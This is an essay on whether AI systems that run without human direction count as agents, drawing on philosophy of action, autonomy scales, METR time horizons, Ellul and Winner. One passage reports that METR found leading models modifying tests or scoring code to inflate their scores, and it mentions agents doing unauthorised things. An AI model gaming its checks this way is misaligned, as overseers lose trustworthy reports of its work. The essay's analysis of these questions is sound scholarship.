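# Machine autonomy and machine agency: whether systems that act beyond human control are agents

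## The claim that machines have taken over agency

Agency is the capacity to perform actions, and an agent is anything that has it. Philosophers of action long wrote almost entirely about healthy adult humans, whose agency nobody seriously doubted. They later extended their questions about agency to infants, animals and even single-celled organisms. They now ask them about machines because of the spread of the "AI agent", a program that takes a series of steps towards a task, usually with software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. These programs can work for long stretches without human direction, and in 2026 a few did things that nobody had authorised. Many people conclude that machines have become agents in the full sense of the word.

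The historian Yuval Noah Harari often argues that AI is an agent because it can act without human direction. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) has the transcript of a talk he gave at Davos that January. He told the audience that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent", and explained that it can learn, change and make decisions by itself. A person with a knife decides whether to cut salad or to murder someone, but he compared AI to a knife that decides for itself. He had linked agency to independence from humans even more closely in Tokyo the year before. According to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), he called AI the first technology that can make decisions "without our help or intervention". The inference matters because Harari went on at Davos to ask whether countries should recognise AIs as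 legal persons.

"Machines have overtaken agency" can mean that machines now have agency, which is a claim about what machines are, or that they have taken agency away from people, which is a claim about how much say people still have. Harari also makes the second claim. In GZERO Media's *AI is a “social weapon of mass destruction” to humanity*, he calls AI the first technology in history that can "take power away from us". "Agency" in this second sense is close to its meaning in the social sciences. *Agency* (Vorhölter, 2024) explains that anthropologists have used the word to study how people try to influence or change the world they live in, and how they act within powerful structures or resist them.

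Either claim could be true without the other. Harari said at Keio that officers used to spend days choosing what to bomb, whereas software now picks targets in seconds and, by one account he had heard, the human check takes no more than 30 seconds. If that is accurate, the officers have lost much of their say over who gets killed, even if the software is not an agent. Equally, a machine in a laboratory could be an agent without taking any decisions away from people.

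People can lose power to something that is not an agent, a point that Harari's comparison at Davos blurs. He likened AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom a British king invited to fight his wars, and who then took his land. The mercenaries were agents before they came to Britain, but a flood could have taken the same land from the king. That people can lose power to AI is therefore no evidence that AI is more like the mercenaries than like a flood.

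### The basic notions

Philosophers distinguish actions, which an agent does, from events that merely happen. The philosopher Hong Yu Wong gives the standard sort of example in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025). A person may raise a hand to greet a friend, or the hand may go up because a researcher has applied a magnetic pulse to the person's brain. The movement may look the same, but the person does something only in the greeting. The distinction also applies to thinking, since a person may reason her way to a solution or have it come to her while her mind wanders. Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, points out that we deal with a thing, explain it and appraise it differently depending on whether we class it as a doing or a mere happening.

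Control, in the sense needed here, is the ability of a person or institution to stop, correct or steer what a system does. It is a relation between people and a system, so people can lose control because the system changed, or because they stopped paying attention, or because they never built an off switch. Operational autonomy is a system's ability to run and select its behaviour without a human intervening while it does so. (Philosophers also use "autonomy" for a person's self-government by values of her own, which is a much richer thing.)

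Moral agency is the capacity to be bound by moral requirements and to be rightly praised or blamed. A being has moral status, by contrast, if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A newborn child has moral status, but nobody blames it for crying. A dog digging up a bone in a flower bed looks like an agent of some kind, but few people think it is doing anything morally wrong. Showing that a machine is an agent would therefore leave open whether anyone could rightly blame it or wrong it.

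### Two senses of "acts"

English uses the verb "act" both for acid acting on metal and for a person signing a contract, and most of the dispute is about the difference between these senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry begins with the broad sense, in which any two things that affect each other causally "act on" each other and agency is "virtually everywhere". It then sets that sense aside for the narrower and more usual one, in which agency is the performance of intentional actions. Wong reports that some sceptics hear all talk of AI doing things in the broad sense. To them it is only a manner of speaking, like saying that volcanoes destroy villages or that detergent cleans stains.

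The word "autonomously" makes the ambiguity harder to see. "The system acted autonomously" can mean that the program ran for six hours without anyone touching the keyboard, or that an agent did something on its own initiative. An engineer can check the first meaning in the logs, but not the second. A writer who establishes that the program ran unattended for six hours and then describes this as the machine's own initiative has assumed what needed to be proved.

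Wong separates two questions. The problem of action is whether a behaviour is an exercise of a system's agency or merely something that happens to it. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers could start with the problem of action when they studied adult humans, because everyone already granted that adult humans are agents. They can't start there with machines, because asking which of a program's actions were autonomous assumes that it performs actions.

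### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the popular inference looks like this:

1. Some systems act without human intervention, and sometimes beyond human control.
2. Whatever acts without human intervention directs its own behaviour.
3. Whatever directs its own behaviour is an agent.
4. So these systems are agents.

People who think that machines have taken agency away from us often add a further step:

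5. Where a machine acts in a person's place, that person's agency has passed to the machine.

The conclusion at 4 follows from 1, 2 and 3, provided that each phrase keeps the same meaning throughout. If "act" means what acid does, premise 1 is easy to establish, but premise 2 has to hold for acid as well, which eats through a pipe without anyone intervening and directs nothing. If "act" means what a person does, premise 2 is much more plausible, but premise 1 already amounts to the claim that the systems perform actions in the sense in which only agents do, so the remaining steps are unnecessary.

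The argument could still succeed if a defender found a sense of "act" that acid fails to meet and that a machine could be shown to meet without first deciding that it is an agent. One possible sense is reaching an outcome from many starting points by adjusting behaviour to obstacles, which acid does not do. On that reading, each premise needs different support.

Premise 1 needs evidence about particular systems and a decision about what counts as intervention. People write the program, train it, give it the task and pay for the electricity, so "without human intervention" can only mean that nobody steps in during the run. The clause about control needs more evidence, because anybody might have been able to stop a system that nobody was watching. Unwanted behaviour is not enough to show that a system was beyond control either. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported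 in 2025 that leading models had modified tests or scoring code to raise their own scores. The models' developers presumably did not want this, but they may have been able to prevent or reverse it.

Premise 2 needs a reason to infer "this is directing itself" from "nobody else is directing this". Nobody directs a river that cuts a new channel, but the river doesn't direct itself either. At a symposium in May 2026, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that AI agents fall short of self-direction as he understands it, because they interact with their surroundings and adapt to them in pursuit of goals that somebody else assigned. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the written report of that event, also records the philosopher Jeff Sebo's warning against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, since biology and upbringing shape human goals too. Whether premise 2 is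 true of AI agents thus depends partly on whether selecting the means is enough for directing oneself, or whether the ends must be one's own as well.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what agency is, and some accounts of agency are more demanding than others. Sebo distinguished three levels at the symposium. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which he associated most closely with adult humans, adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. A self-directing machine might easily reach the lowest level without reaching the other two. Premise 3 and the conclusion would then be true only for minimal agency.

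Step 5 does not follow from the others. It assumes that the machine gains whatever agency the person loses. In ordinary delegation, though, a manager who hands a job to an employee keeps her own capacity to act, and the employee uses a capacity he already had.

People can also stop making a choice without a machine taking it over. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen in software work. When a coding agent adds a feature to a program, it also sets how long the feature keeps users' data and whether personal details go into the logs. A developer approves the change, but the paper notes that possibly nobody made those choices deliberately. Establishing step 5 requires showing that the person can do less than before, that the machine is an agent, and that the machine gained what the person lost. The coding case supports at most a weak version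 of the first claim, since the developer could have read the change more carefully.

### "Agent" as a technical term

Some of the argument's appeal comes from vocabulary. Computer scientists were calling programs agents decades before anyone sold an "AI agent", and they had a good practical reason. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), describes a loop in which an agent receives percepts from its environment through sensors and acts on that environment through effectors, the parts of the system that can change its surroundings. Their definition, reproduced in course notes from Simon Fraser University, covers anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving and acting in this way. How well the agent does depends on a performance measure, a criterion of success. Russell and Norvig consider asking the agent how happy it is with its performance, but they reply that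 some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves.

With this scheme an engineer can describe a chess program and a cleaning robot in the same terms and compare designs for either. The scheme doesn't address whether the program intends to do anything. By its 2020 edition the textbook defined the whole field as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". Wong complains that this makes the agency of artificial systems an undefended premise. The complaint seems a little harsh on the textbook, since authors may stipulate what a technical term means without defending it. But it is fair against any reader who takes "perform actions" in the everyday sense and supposes computer science has established that artificial systems do so.

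A definition this wide raises the question of what isn't an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, try to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, and that senses and changes that environment over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it will sense later. The last condition excludes many programs. For example, when a program adds up a column of figures and stops, its output doesn't affect anything it will read later. A thermostat meets the definition, because it senses the temperature and switches on the heating, which changes the temperature it will sense next. Franklin and Graesser accept this result and put the thermostat at the bottom of a scale that has human beings at the top. A philosopher would question the word "own". Somebody else set the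 dial, so the thermostat's "own agenda" can't mean much more than a target built into the device.

Other computer scientists define agents more broadly. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* counts anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including a person, a dog, a worm, the wind, gravity and a lamp. It distinguishes purposive agents, which have preferences and act to bring about the states they prefer. Whether to treat a thing as purposive is a modelling assumption that suits some applications and not others, so a dog may be purposive in one model and part of "nature" in another.

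An engineer who calls a thermostat an agent and a philosopher who denies that it is one may not actually disagree. The engineer has chosen a description that helps with design, while the philosopher is asking whether the thermostat has a certain capacity, however anyone chooses to model it. They talk past each other when someone takes a sentence that is true by definition in the engineer's vocabulary, such as "AI agents act on their environment", and presents it as a discovery about agency in the philosopher's sense.

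This still happens among specialists. IVADO, the Canadian AI research consortium, held the May 2026 symposium because it saw "conceptual slippage" between the two uses, in the public and sometimes in scientific writing. The philosophers and AI researchers who spoke there did not agree on what counts as agency. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, offered goal-directedness, long-term planning, direct impact on the world and flexible behaviour as technical indicators of agency, and argued that the forms of agency that matter for safety don't require consciousness. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran argued that an agent must actively maintain itself and that outcomes must matter to it. He thought living things meet that condition and current AI does not, so he proposed calling current AI intelligence without agency. But he also thought that AI is profoundly changing how people exercise and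 delegate their own agency.

Maharaj attributed much of the disagreement to translation between vocabularies, and that seems right for her and Barandiaran, who use the word "agency" for different purposes. The ethicist Dominic Martin defined agency by representations of the world, motivational states such as goals, and the capacity to act on both, and he thought the threshold might be lower than people assume. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, on the same panel, denied that large language models (the text-producing systems that current AI agents run on) are agents in any meaningful sense, arguing that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Martin's and Hattiangadi's criteria are fairly similar, so even if they agreed on terms, they would still have to settle which of these states the machines actually have.

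Cheong and colleagues approached the problem from software engineering. On 1 October 2026 they searched PhilPapers, a large index of philosophy, for published work on the ethics of AI agents, and ended up with 33 peer-reviewed papers. They found that the two fields differ most clearly over agency. Software engineers use "agent" for software that acts on its own, while philosophers tie agency to intentionality and mental states. Because the search required the phrase "AI agent" or "agentic AI", it would tend to miss philosophers who write about artificial agency under other names, and the sample is limited evidence about the philosophy of action as a whole.

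One passage they quote shows how easily a writer can move between "agency" and "autonomy". In a 2023 paper, J. N. Onyeukaziri starts from the idea that AIs might do blameworthy things, then calls them "intelligent systems, otherwise known as agents", and infers from their being agents that they have, or may have, autonomy. The popular inference runs the other way, from autonomy to agency, but it also relies on treating one term as a synonym for another.

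The confusion can affect how software teams report failures. A team may write in an incident report that "the agent decided" to delete a file. Cheong and colleagues object that the phrase names no accountable person, and they recommend that teams record the agent and configuration that produced each change and the person who approved it. They also suspect that such wording may shift perceived responsibility away from the companies that sell and deploy these systems. They present this as an open question that researchers could test by showing people short scenarios worded in different ways.

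## What it means for a machine to be autonomous

"Autonomous" can mean that nobody is directing a machine or that the machine is directing itself, which is partly why the step from the first to the second looks small. The word also has several meanings in between, and companies that sell AI agents emphasise different ones. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition is about working without help, while Anthropic's is about choosing the steps.

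### Five things called autonomy

In the least demanding sense, a machine is autonomous if it runs unattended. A sump pump, for example, sits in a pit under a cellar floor. When water lifts its float, the float closes a switch, and the motor runs until the water level drops. The pump may do this for ten years without anyone checking it.

Another sense of autonomy is choosing the means to an end that somebody else has set. A driver types a destination into a satnav, and the satnav picks one route from a vast number. An AI agent told to fix a bug picks which files to open and which tests to run. The pump has no such choice, since it can respond to water in only one way. A system does not have to run unattended to choose means. The driver may overrule the satnav at every junction, and it will work out a new route each time.

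The 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook uses the word in another sense. A system is autonomous to the extent that its behavior depends on its own experience rather than on knowledge its designers built in. Russell and Norvig imagine a clockmaker who knows that a clock's owner will travel to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to reset the hands that day. The clock would show the right time, but they think the intelligence would belong to the clockmaker. A spam filter that learns from the messages its user deletes is more autonomous in this sense than the clock, even though its only task is sorting mail.

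Large language models are hard to classify under this definition. Their abilities come almost entirely from training rather than hand-written rules, but developers choose the training data and normally stop training the model before they release it. The definition doesn't settle whether such training is the system's own experience or just a new way of building abilities in.

People also call a system autonomous when it chooses its ends, meaning what it aims at. A cat that gives up on a mouse and goes to lie in the sun has switched from one end to another, and nobody assigned it either one. (Evolution gave the cat its appetites, much as designers give machines their goals. Whether that makes the cat's goals any less its own is a separate dispute.) Choosing a means can be mistaken for choosing an end. An AI agent writing a report may look for a dataset that its user never mentioned, but it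 is choosing a means, because the report requires the dataset.

The most demanding sense of autonomy is self-government, directing oneself by one's own values or principles. A cat chooses its own ends, such as catching a mouse, but as far as anyone can tell it never asks whether it ought to want them. A salesman who resigns because he has come to think his work is dishonest has asked that kind of question and acted on the answer.

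### Self-government

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and the Greeks applied it to cities that made their own laws. Immanuel Kant applied it to the will in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he defined autonomy as the will's property of being a law to itself. Suppose someone is honest only because she wants to keep her good name. Her principle depends on that desire, so she would have no reason to be honest if she were certain that nobody would find out. Kant called this heteronomy, or law from elsewhere, even though the desire is hers. Suppose instead that she refuses to lie even when a lie would do her no harm, because she is acting on a principle that she could will everybody to follow. Kant thought that her will is autonomous only in this second case, because the principle's authority over her comes from her own reason and not from anything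 she happens to want.

Autonomy in Kant's sense depends on why one follows a rule. It has little to do with being left alone or doing as one pleases, and much unsupervised human behaviour would fail his test. A machine wouldn't pass merely because its developers had trained it never to lie.

Most philosophers who write about personal autonomy today have dropped Kant's link between autonomy and morality, because a selfish person can also run her own life. They usually set two kinds of condition, which John Christman calls competency and authenticity in his survey of the subject. Competency requires that a person be able to reason, plan and control herself, without disabling compulsion or self-deception. Authenticity requires that the desires and values that move her be her own. In one well-known version, which draws on Harry Frankfurt, she must want to be moved by the desires that move her.

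A capable planner who owes all her convictions to a cult has competency but probably lacks authenticity. Asking people to reflect on their convictions isn't a sufficient test of authenticity, because she will endorse hers if the indoctrination worked. Christman also takes history into account, requiring that she would not feel alienated from her convictions if she understood how she had acquired them.

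An AI agent that plans well and corrects its mistakes might satisfy a fair part of the competency condition. Authenticity is harder to assess, but it doesn't depend on how many hours the agent spends unattended. A political prisoner under constant guard may govern herself by her own principles, and a compulsive gambler may fail to do so even when nobody interferes with him.

### The engineering sense and the moral sense

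In a 2014 book chapter, Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguished three roles that artificial systems can play as agents. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, explains all three and accepts the first two. A machine can be causally efficacious, meaning it makes a real difference to what happens in combination with the people who make and use it. A search engine is one example. Johnson thinks a search engine differs from a hammer because its makers have built the specifications of the task into it.

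A machine can also act on someone's behalf, as a trading program does when it buys shares for a client who would once have phoned a stockbroker. The client sets the limits but doesn't specify every step. Johnson and Noorman treat the comparison with a human representative as only an analogy. They deny that a traffic light and a traffic officer are morally interchangeable, even though both may do the same job at a junction.

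Johnson and Noorman distinguish two meanings of the remaining role, that of an autonomous agent. In the engineering sense, an autonomous system operates independently of human control. In the moral sense, an autonomous being freely chooses how to act, and without that capacity it would make no sense to have rules about how the being ought to behave. They hold that machines can be autonomous in the engineering sense but only humans in the moral sense, and they warn that confusing the two can have moral consequences.

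Tollon thinks that separating the engineering and moral senses of "autonomy" is not enough, because the word is misleading in either sense. He uses an argument from Richard Alterman against the engineering sense. In practice, a system runs, hits an error, goes back to the engineers and runs again, whereas the usual picture is that they get it ready and it then runs by itself. The resulting intelligence is a joint product of people and machine, so Tollon concludes that AI systems are not "independent of human control" at the level of their design. He objects to Johnson's version of the moral sense because it depends on a contested theory of free will, on which nobody chooses freely if prior causes determine every choice. Anyone who adopts Johnson's version has to settle the free will debate before saying whether a machine is autonomous.

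The objection to the moral sense seems right, at least against Johnson's version. We can use competency and authenticity conditions to describe self-government without taking that stand on free will. The objection to the engineering sense shows only who deserves credit for a system's abilities, but a pump that needed three visits from a plumber in its first month may still run unattended for the next ten years. Engineers can keep the term if they say which period they mean.

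Tollon also gives an example of what goes wrong when a writer switches between senses of "autonomy". A person programs a target into a military drone, the drone flies there and strikes without further help, and the people at the site turn out to be civilians. The drone was autonomous from take-off, but the error was human and we would not hold the drone morally responsible. Tollon quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's remark that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". The remark is plausible if "autonomy" means self-government, but not if it means flying without help.

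### Levels of autonomy

Engineers who design AI agents have to decide how much a system should do before it checks with someone, so a scale of autonomy is more useful to them than a yes-or-no definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrates each with the same model, the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

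| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports while the user plans the work | Run the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works in parallel with the user | Edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for guidance on directions and references | Pause it and request changes, but not take over |
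| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the full report without asking anything | Read the logs or press an emergency off-switch |

The model and tools are the same in every row, so on this account developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and a very capable agent can be at level 1. Even a level 5 agent has an off-switch, so an agent could be fully autonomous by this definition and still be under human control.

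The scale doesn't always measure human involvement, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI. An agent that takes orders from another program every few seconds has low autonomy by their definition, even if no human has looked at either program for a week. Their proposed test also doesn't quite fit the definition, because its result depends heavily on how capable the agent is, while the definition is about how its developers designed it. An evaluator would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add a little more help in each round until it succeeded. The amount of help it needed would determine its level.

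Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their first example, an agent can use only a calculator but runs constantly in the background, processing large volumes of calculations without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. In the second, an agent has many tools but deliberately asks its user for feedback, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy.

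The two programs show that supervision and range of action can vary independently, but not that either program is an agent in the philosophers' sense. Feng and colleagues use "intention" broadly for any impetus to action, and acknowledge that some people deny that artificial agents can form true intentions. In their examples, agency also increases with the number of tools, whereas a carpenter who loses her toolbox can do less but is no less an agent.

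### Autonomy as the absence of retained authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026), a theoretical paper, defines autonomy by authority instead of supervision. Under its definition, an agent is autonomous when nobody holds an operative mandate over it, and "delegated" when somebody does. A mandate is an authorisation that someone creates for the agent to act on their behalf, and that they can revoke. The source of the agent's goals makes no difference, so somebody could write all of them and then make the agent autonomous by giving up authority over how it pursues them. Its owner could even keep the power to shut it down, since Ferreira distinguishes being able to stop a machine from having authority over what it does.

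Ferreira's classification differs from Feng and colleagues' scale. Their level 5 agent, which writes the whole report while its user watches, is a delegated agent for Ferreira as long as the user can revoke the task. A self-driving car is also a delegated agent if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives itself. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself.

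On this definition, a machine's autonomy can also change while the machine stays the same. If the only person with authority over an agent gives up that authority, the agent immediately becomes autonomous. An agent that ignored its instructions and evaded every attempt to stop it would apparently still count as delegated while its mandate stood. Most people who worry about autonomous machines don't mean autonomy in this sense, though the definition may be the right way to decide who has to answer for an agent.

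Ferreira's definition of autonomy applies only to systems that already count as agents, so no one can use it to argue that a system is an agent because it is autonomous. Ferreira requires an agent to have standing intentions, perception of its situation, some appraisal of what matters in it, selection of behaviour under constraints, and revision in light of feedback. A thermostat doesn't meet these requirements. Ferreira treats the temperature that someone sets on it as a minimal mandate, so the thermostat is a delegated system but not a delegated agent. If nobody had a mandate over it, it would be an "unmandated system", but still not an autonomous agent.

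### What METR's time horizon measures

A widely shared chart from METR plots the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can do, expressed as the time a skilled human needs for that task. Because the unit is hours, the chart is easy to misread as showing how long each model can run without help, an interpretation METR explicitly rejects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

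METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability *p* that an agent completes a task that takes a human time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has an even chance. The machine's own running time appears nowhere in the formula, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

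The horizon is also not a cutoff beyond which the agent always fails. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In January, METR (2026) had reported that it timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent but hardly change their doubling time.

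Equal multiples of task length on the chart can represent very different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks get barely any harder for AI as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

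*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. Models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The commentator Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that time horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

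Even a perfect version of the chart would not measure agency. Most people would call a dog an agent, but it would fail every task in METR's suite. The tasks also come with instructions and a clear criterion of success, so they test how well a system pursues a goal someone else has set. On some accounts, a long horizon could still be indirect evidence of agency. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem, so a machine that succeeds must keep adjusting to obstacles. But the evidence would then be that the machine adjusts, and the number of hours would add little.

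### The pump and the employee

The sump pump has operational autonomy without any evident agency, although a definition as broad as Franklin and Graesser's, which counts a thermostat as an agent, might count the pump as well. The pump could be said to direct itself, since its own float turns it on. If that is all self-direction means, the premise that unattended systems direct themselves is true of the pump, but the next premise, that whatever directs itself is an agent, becomes hard to believe.

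An employee under close supervision is the reverse case. Suppose a new clerk in an insurance office has a manager who chooses which file she opens next and reads every letter before she sends it. She has very little operational autonomy, but she writes the letters, and nobody would say that they merely happen to her. If the manager stops checking her work in her second month, she has much more operational autonomy, but she is no more an agent than she was in the first month.

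A defender of the link between autonomy and agency can reasonably reply that the clerk still has an inner independence that the pump never had. She understands her instructions, decides to follow them, and could refuse to write a letter she thought dishonest. On this view, the manager restricts only what she may do, and she keeps the kind of autonomy that matters for agency.

The reply is right about the clerk, but the popular argument still fails. Her inner independence is the same whether the manager is watching or on holiday, so nobody could infer it from the manager's absence. Nor can anyone infer a machine's inner independence from its running overnight unwatched.

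It is also unclear how much independence the reply requires. An action seems to need to come from the agent in some way, though philosophers disagree about how. If the manager seized the clerk's hand and moved the pen, the signature would not be the clerk's action. But full self-government can't be necessary, since a toddler who throws a spoon is doing something, and so is a smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing that he didn't want it. AI agents are a harder case than the pump because they choose among many means and change course when one fails, and some accounts of agency require little more than that.

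## Technology beyond anyone's control

The clerk's manager could have come back from holiday at any time, and anyone could have unplugged the pump. People who worry about autonomous machines usually fear something worse, a technology that nobody can stop. Many of them treat the loss of control as a sign that the technology has become an agent. In step 5 of the popular argument, the machine also gains the agency that people lost.

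### Three ways of lacking control

"Nobody is in control" can mean that nobody intervenes, that nobody can intervene in time, or that nobody can steer the outcome at all.

If nobody intervenes, people may still have all the control they want, as the owner of the sump pump does.

Whether people can intervene in time depends as much on how quickly they can act as on how quickly the process runs. Someone can reach a plug in two or three seconds, which is fast enough for a food mixer but too slow for a program that trades shares in milliseconds. An alarm or a faster switch might restore control without changing the process.

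Extra time doesn't help if nobody can change the outcome at all. But control is often a matter of degree, since people may be able to slow a process or soften its effects without being able to end it.

An avalanche can be beyond control in both of these last ways. The snow can reach the speed of motorway traffic within seconds of breaking loose, so a skier below has no time to act, and nobody can turn or stop it. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, doctors had months to respond, but they had no vaccine and did not know that a virus caused the disease. Some cities seem to have reduced deaths by closing schools and theatres, but nobody could end the pandemic.

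An AI system that nobody can stop is not necessarily an agent, because the inability to stop it is a fact about the people trying. Nobody concludes that an avalanche is an agent because a skier couldn't stop it. Some people might argue that a virus is a very simple kind of agent, but they would have to point to something the virus does, rather than to health officers' failure to contain it.

People can also control something at one time but not at another. Ski patrols set off small avalanches with explosives before they open a slope, because snow is much easier to manage before it starts to move.

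### Ellul's autonomous technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that technology had already escaped human direction. His subject was "technique", which he defined as all the methods "rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity (quoted in Heystee, 2023, *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*). The term covers much more than machines, including police work, advertising and the running of a factory.

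Ellul thought that older societies used techniques in limited areas of life, made little effort to improve them, and fitted them to existing purposes. He believed this had changed since about the end of the eighteenth century, partly because efficiency had begun to determine people's choices. He argued that once people have calculated which method is most efficient, they have nothing left to decide. Heystee compares this to deciding whether 4 is greater than 3. People mostly accept the result gladly, because the efficient method wins wars and produces more goods.

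Ellul also argued that techniques multiply without anyone planning it, because each one creates problems that only further techniques can solve. More productive machines required new commercial methods to make the best use of them. Producing and consuming so many goods drew people into cities, and life in crowded cities required town planning and mass entertainment. The techniques also depend on one another, so Ellul thought people could not keep the good ones and drop the rest. His example was atomic energy, which he believed scientists could reach only by developing the bomb first.

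Ellul concluded that technique had become autonomous, meaning that it develops according to its own standard of efficiency and that no outside standard, including morality, limits it. This resembles Kant's idea of a will that is a law to itself, except that Ellul's account involves no will. Ellul often writes as though technique were a being with needs and intolerances, but Heystee explains that he doesn't mean this literally. Technique exists only in what people practise and machines carry out. The process only requires that most people, most of the time, prefer the method that works better.

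The comparison with arithmetic is the weakest part of the argument. Although 4 is greater than 3, someone has to decide what to count, and the railway that burns the least coal may not be the fastest. Ellul describes a person who drops an excellent method after finding it less efficient "from another point of view", but a person has to choose which point of view matters. The atomic example is also doubtful. Enrico Fermi's team ran a nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a bomb, although the bomb project was paying for it. Ellul's claim about growth is more convincing, since a good deal of technical work consists of repairing problems that earlier technical work created.

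### Winner on means and ends

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up Ellul's theme but treated it more cautiously. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) calls the idea of technology following its own course "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asks why so many intelligent people have believed it. In his view, the problem is that the relation between the driver and the car has changed, not that nobody is at the wheel and "the car literally drives itself". We assume that a person starts with an end, picks a tool that serves it, and judges the result by that end. Winner argues that in large technical systems this happens less often than we suppose.

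Langdon Winner describes a common pattern he calls "reverse adaptation", "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His clearest example is the machine-scored tests that American colleges used to select students. A computer could score only what a student could show by marking squares with a pencil during a four-hour examination. Many pupils spent much of their last school year practising for it. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test didn't require any. Schools had wanted a measure of education, but they were starting to teach whatever the test could measure, without anyone necessarily having decided that writing mattered less.

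Winner finds the same pattern in large industries. A big manufacturer depends on suppliers, customers and laws that it doesn't control, and disruption is expensive. Its managers may therefore buy up suppliers, sign long contracts that fix prices, and lobby the legislators who are supposed to regulate the company. A company that began as a means of meeting an existing need ends up helping to determine what people need.

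Large systems can also be hard to stop once started. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise for war on two fronts. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. A single army corps, one of 40, needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, all moving to a precise timetable. Moltke replied that the plan, "once settled", could not be altered. Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who found evidence that the Germans could have changed the plan, so the Kaiser apparently lost control partly because he believed Moltke.

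Schools could neglect writing and the Kaiser could feel helpless without the testing computers or the German trains having any volition. Winner expects some readers to misread him as describing machines with wishes, and he quotes the political theorist George Kateb, who scoffed at the idea that machines would "develop a volition of their own".

### The people behind the machine

A different objection is that describing technology as beyond control hides the people who make the decisions. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, who wrote that "men may be captives, but only of other men". Melman thought that picturing people in the grip of a weapons system makes it harder for them to do anything about the weapons. Aberystwyth University's guide to technological determinism records a similar complaint from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In 1976 he wrote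 that even the most senior managers presented themselves as innocent victims of a technology they accepted no responsibility for.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, applies this objection to AI in an essay. It argues that people set a machine's objectives, and that "loose talk about autonomous machines" distracts from the organisations that deploy them and the incentives and property rules that reward those organisations.

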